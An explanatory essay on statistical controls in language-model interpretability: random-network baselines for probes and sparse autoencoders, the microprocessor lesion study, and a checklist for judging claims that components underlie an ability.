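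The dead salmon was a useful subject because it could not have been thinking. The equivalent for a language model is a network of the same design with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes running a correlation analysis and simple classifiers on such networks, and cites other researchers' tests of several more methods.

The paper's first example uses a copy of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, some of the network's activity correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A **probe**, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, also did better than guessing.

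A statistical correction would remove the chance correlations, but the probe's success isn't due to chance. Even a random network gives "excellent" and "awful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with good reviews. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the link between the words and the labels is real. The mistake is to credit the network with information that was already in the text.

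The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to reach 0.048. Probes on three tasks gave these results, with 100 random networks for each:

| Task | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
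|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of a named place (Pythia-160M) | Much better, even before the first layer | The final layers significantly better |

For the third task, the random networks kept the trained model's token vectors, which already contained much geographic information. A probe on those vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, so the later layers do contribute something. The first row shows that a probe's accuracy on the sentiment task is poor evidence that BERT computed the sentiment, but it doesn't show that BERT has no information about sentiment.

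### Sparse autoencoders on random models

The same doubt applies to learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models. Some copies had entirely random weights, and others kept the trained token vectors. As a control, the researchers also gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time.

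They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored each label by whether the same language model could use it to recognise the tokens that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

The likely reason is that many features of a random model respond to a single token. A feature that is on only for "Tuesday" is easy to label and easy to predict, and finding it requires only that the network give "Tuesday" a consistent vector. To test for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

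entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is each token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

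Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect anything the model learned. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. They also acknowledge that a random network performs a simple computation, which preserves much of the structure of its input, so an autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly.

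Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one, label scores separated the two, but the models had only one layer. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because most words are rare and each has its own meaning, so a feature for a single word already looks meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to any single rare input.

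Some researchers would answer that better methods will fix these faults, which they attribute to particular methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. Others would judge an explanation by whether it is useful in practice, but testing that also requires a baseline. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

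This criticism applies less to evidence from interventions. A random network doesn't write rhyming couplets, so it could not reproduce the experiment in which Claude ended its line with "green". But the paper cites several studies in which causal methods also produced explanations for random networks.

A random network is only one possible control, and each control answers a different question:

| Control | What it tests |
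|---|---|
| All weights random | Whether the result depends on training at all |
| Trained token vectors, random layers | Whether the layers add anything to what the tokens already carry |
| Shuffled labels | Whether the components track the condition or only chance differences between inputs |
| Random rotation of the residual stream | Whether individual units are special or any directions would do |

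Comparing units with randomly chosen directions is particularly relevant to localizers that select residual-stream units. If the top 1 per cent of random directions worked as well as the top 1 per cent of units, the units would have no special status. This comparison can be made by rotating saved activations, which requires no retraining and very little compute.

None of these controls shows that an explanation is the only one that fits. Suppose a model has two components, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who keeps A and sets B to zero gets the right output every time, and could report that A is the mechanism. Another who keeps B and sets A to zero could report the same of B. To show that both matter, someone has to set each component to 1 separately while the input is 0. Each change makes the output 1, which rules out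 the explanations that only A matters or only B matters. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

### A microprocessor with a known answer

Random networks test whether a method returns results when there is nothing to find. Researchers can also test whether a method finds the right answer in a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied, and engineers know what every part does. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, although the simulation ran only long enough to start each game.

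The researchers first disabled one transistor at a time, as in a lesion study. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and about as many had no effect. Another 186 each stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one game happened to need when it started, so it would be naive to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

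Recording activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. The researchers displayed five transistors, and knew that none of them was directly involved in setting that brightness. A method that summarised all the activity with six patterns, similar in purpose to independent component analysis, did better. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But these matches didn't explain how the chip processes information, and the researchers could recognise them only because they already knew what the signals were.

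Jonas and Kording urge caution about generalising from a chip to a brain, and the same caution applies to language models. Designers gave the chip separate modules, whereas training shapes a model without such a plan. The study shows that researchers can get an orderly result, such as a strong response or a lesion that impairs only one behaviour, and still be badly wrong about what a part does. It doesn't show that the methods must fail on language models.

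*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers can intervene in a model far more freely than in a brain and can also build controls such as random networks. The first point is a common response to concerns about false findings, but complete access does not guarantee understanding. Jonas and Kording could record and change every transistor in a microprocessor, and their analyses still did not explain how it worked.

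Jonas and Kording said that their search for Donkey Kong transistors lacked an experiment that isolated one computation. Starting a video game involves many operations, and they could not choose which instructions the chip ran. With a language model, researchers can come closer to isolating one computation by using pairs of prompts that differ in one small detail, as Han and colleagues did. Han and colleagues also tested each ablation on 45 other tasks, which is a much harder test of specialisation than comparing three games. The advantage of studying a language model therefore depends on the experiments. A study that ablates a few units and runs two or three broad tests has the same weakness as the transistor search.

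Jonas and Kording also recommend trying methods on systems with known answers before relying on them elsewhere. Liu and Chen tested interventions this way by planting hidden pathways in language models, but few of the methods for finding components have had a comparable test.

### A checklist for published scans

These questions apply to any study that claims to have found the components responsible for an ability or concept:

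1. How many components, layers and contrasts did the researchers test, and did they correct for that number? If they kept a fixed percentage, do separate halves of the inputs give similar lists?
2. How large is the difference between targets and controls, apart from its p-value?
3. Did they measure the effect on inputs that played no part in choosing the components, the layer or the strength of the intervention?
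4. How often is the component active in ordinary text where the concept is absent, and how common is the concept there?
5. Does the same analysis give a clearly weaker result on an untrained network, or with shuffled labels?
6. Did changing the components affect the intended ability more than other abilities, and more than changing equally active components did?
7. Which other explanations would fit the same results, and did any experiment distinguish between them?
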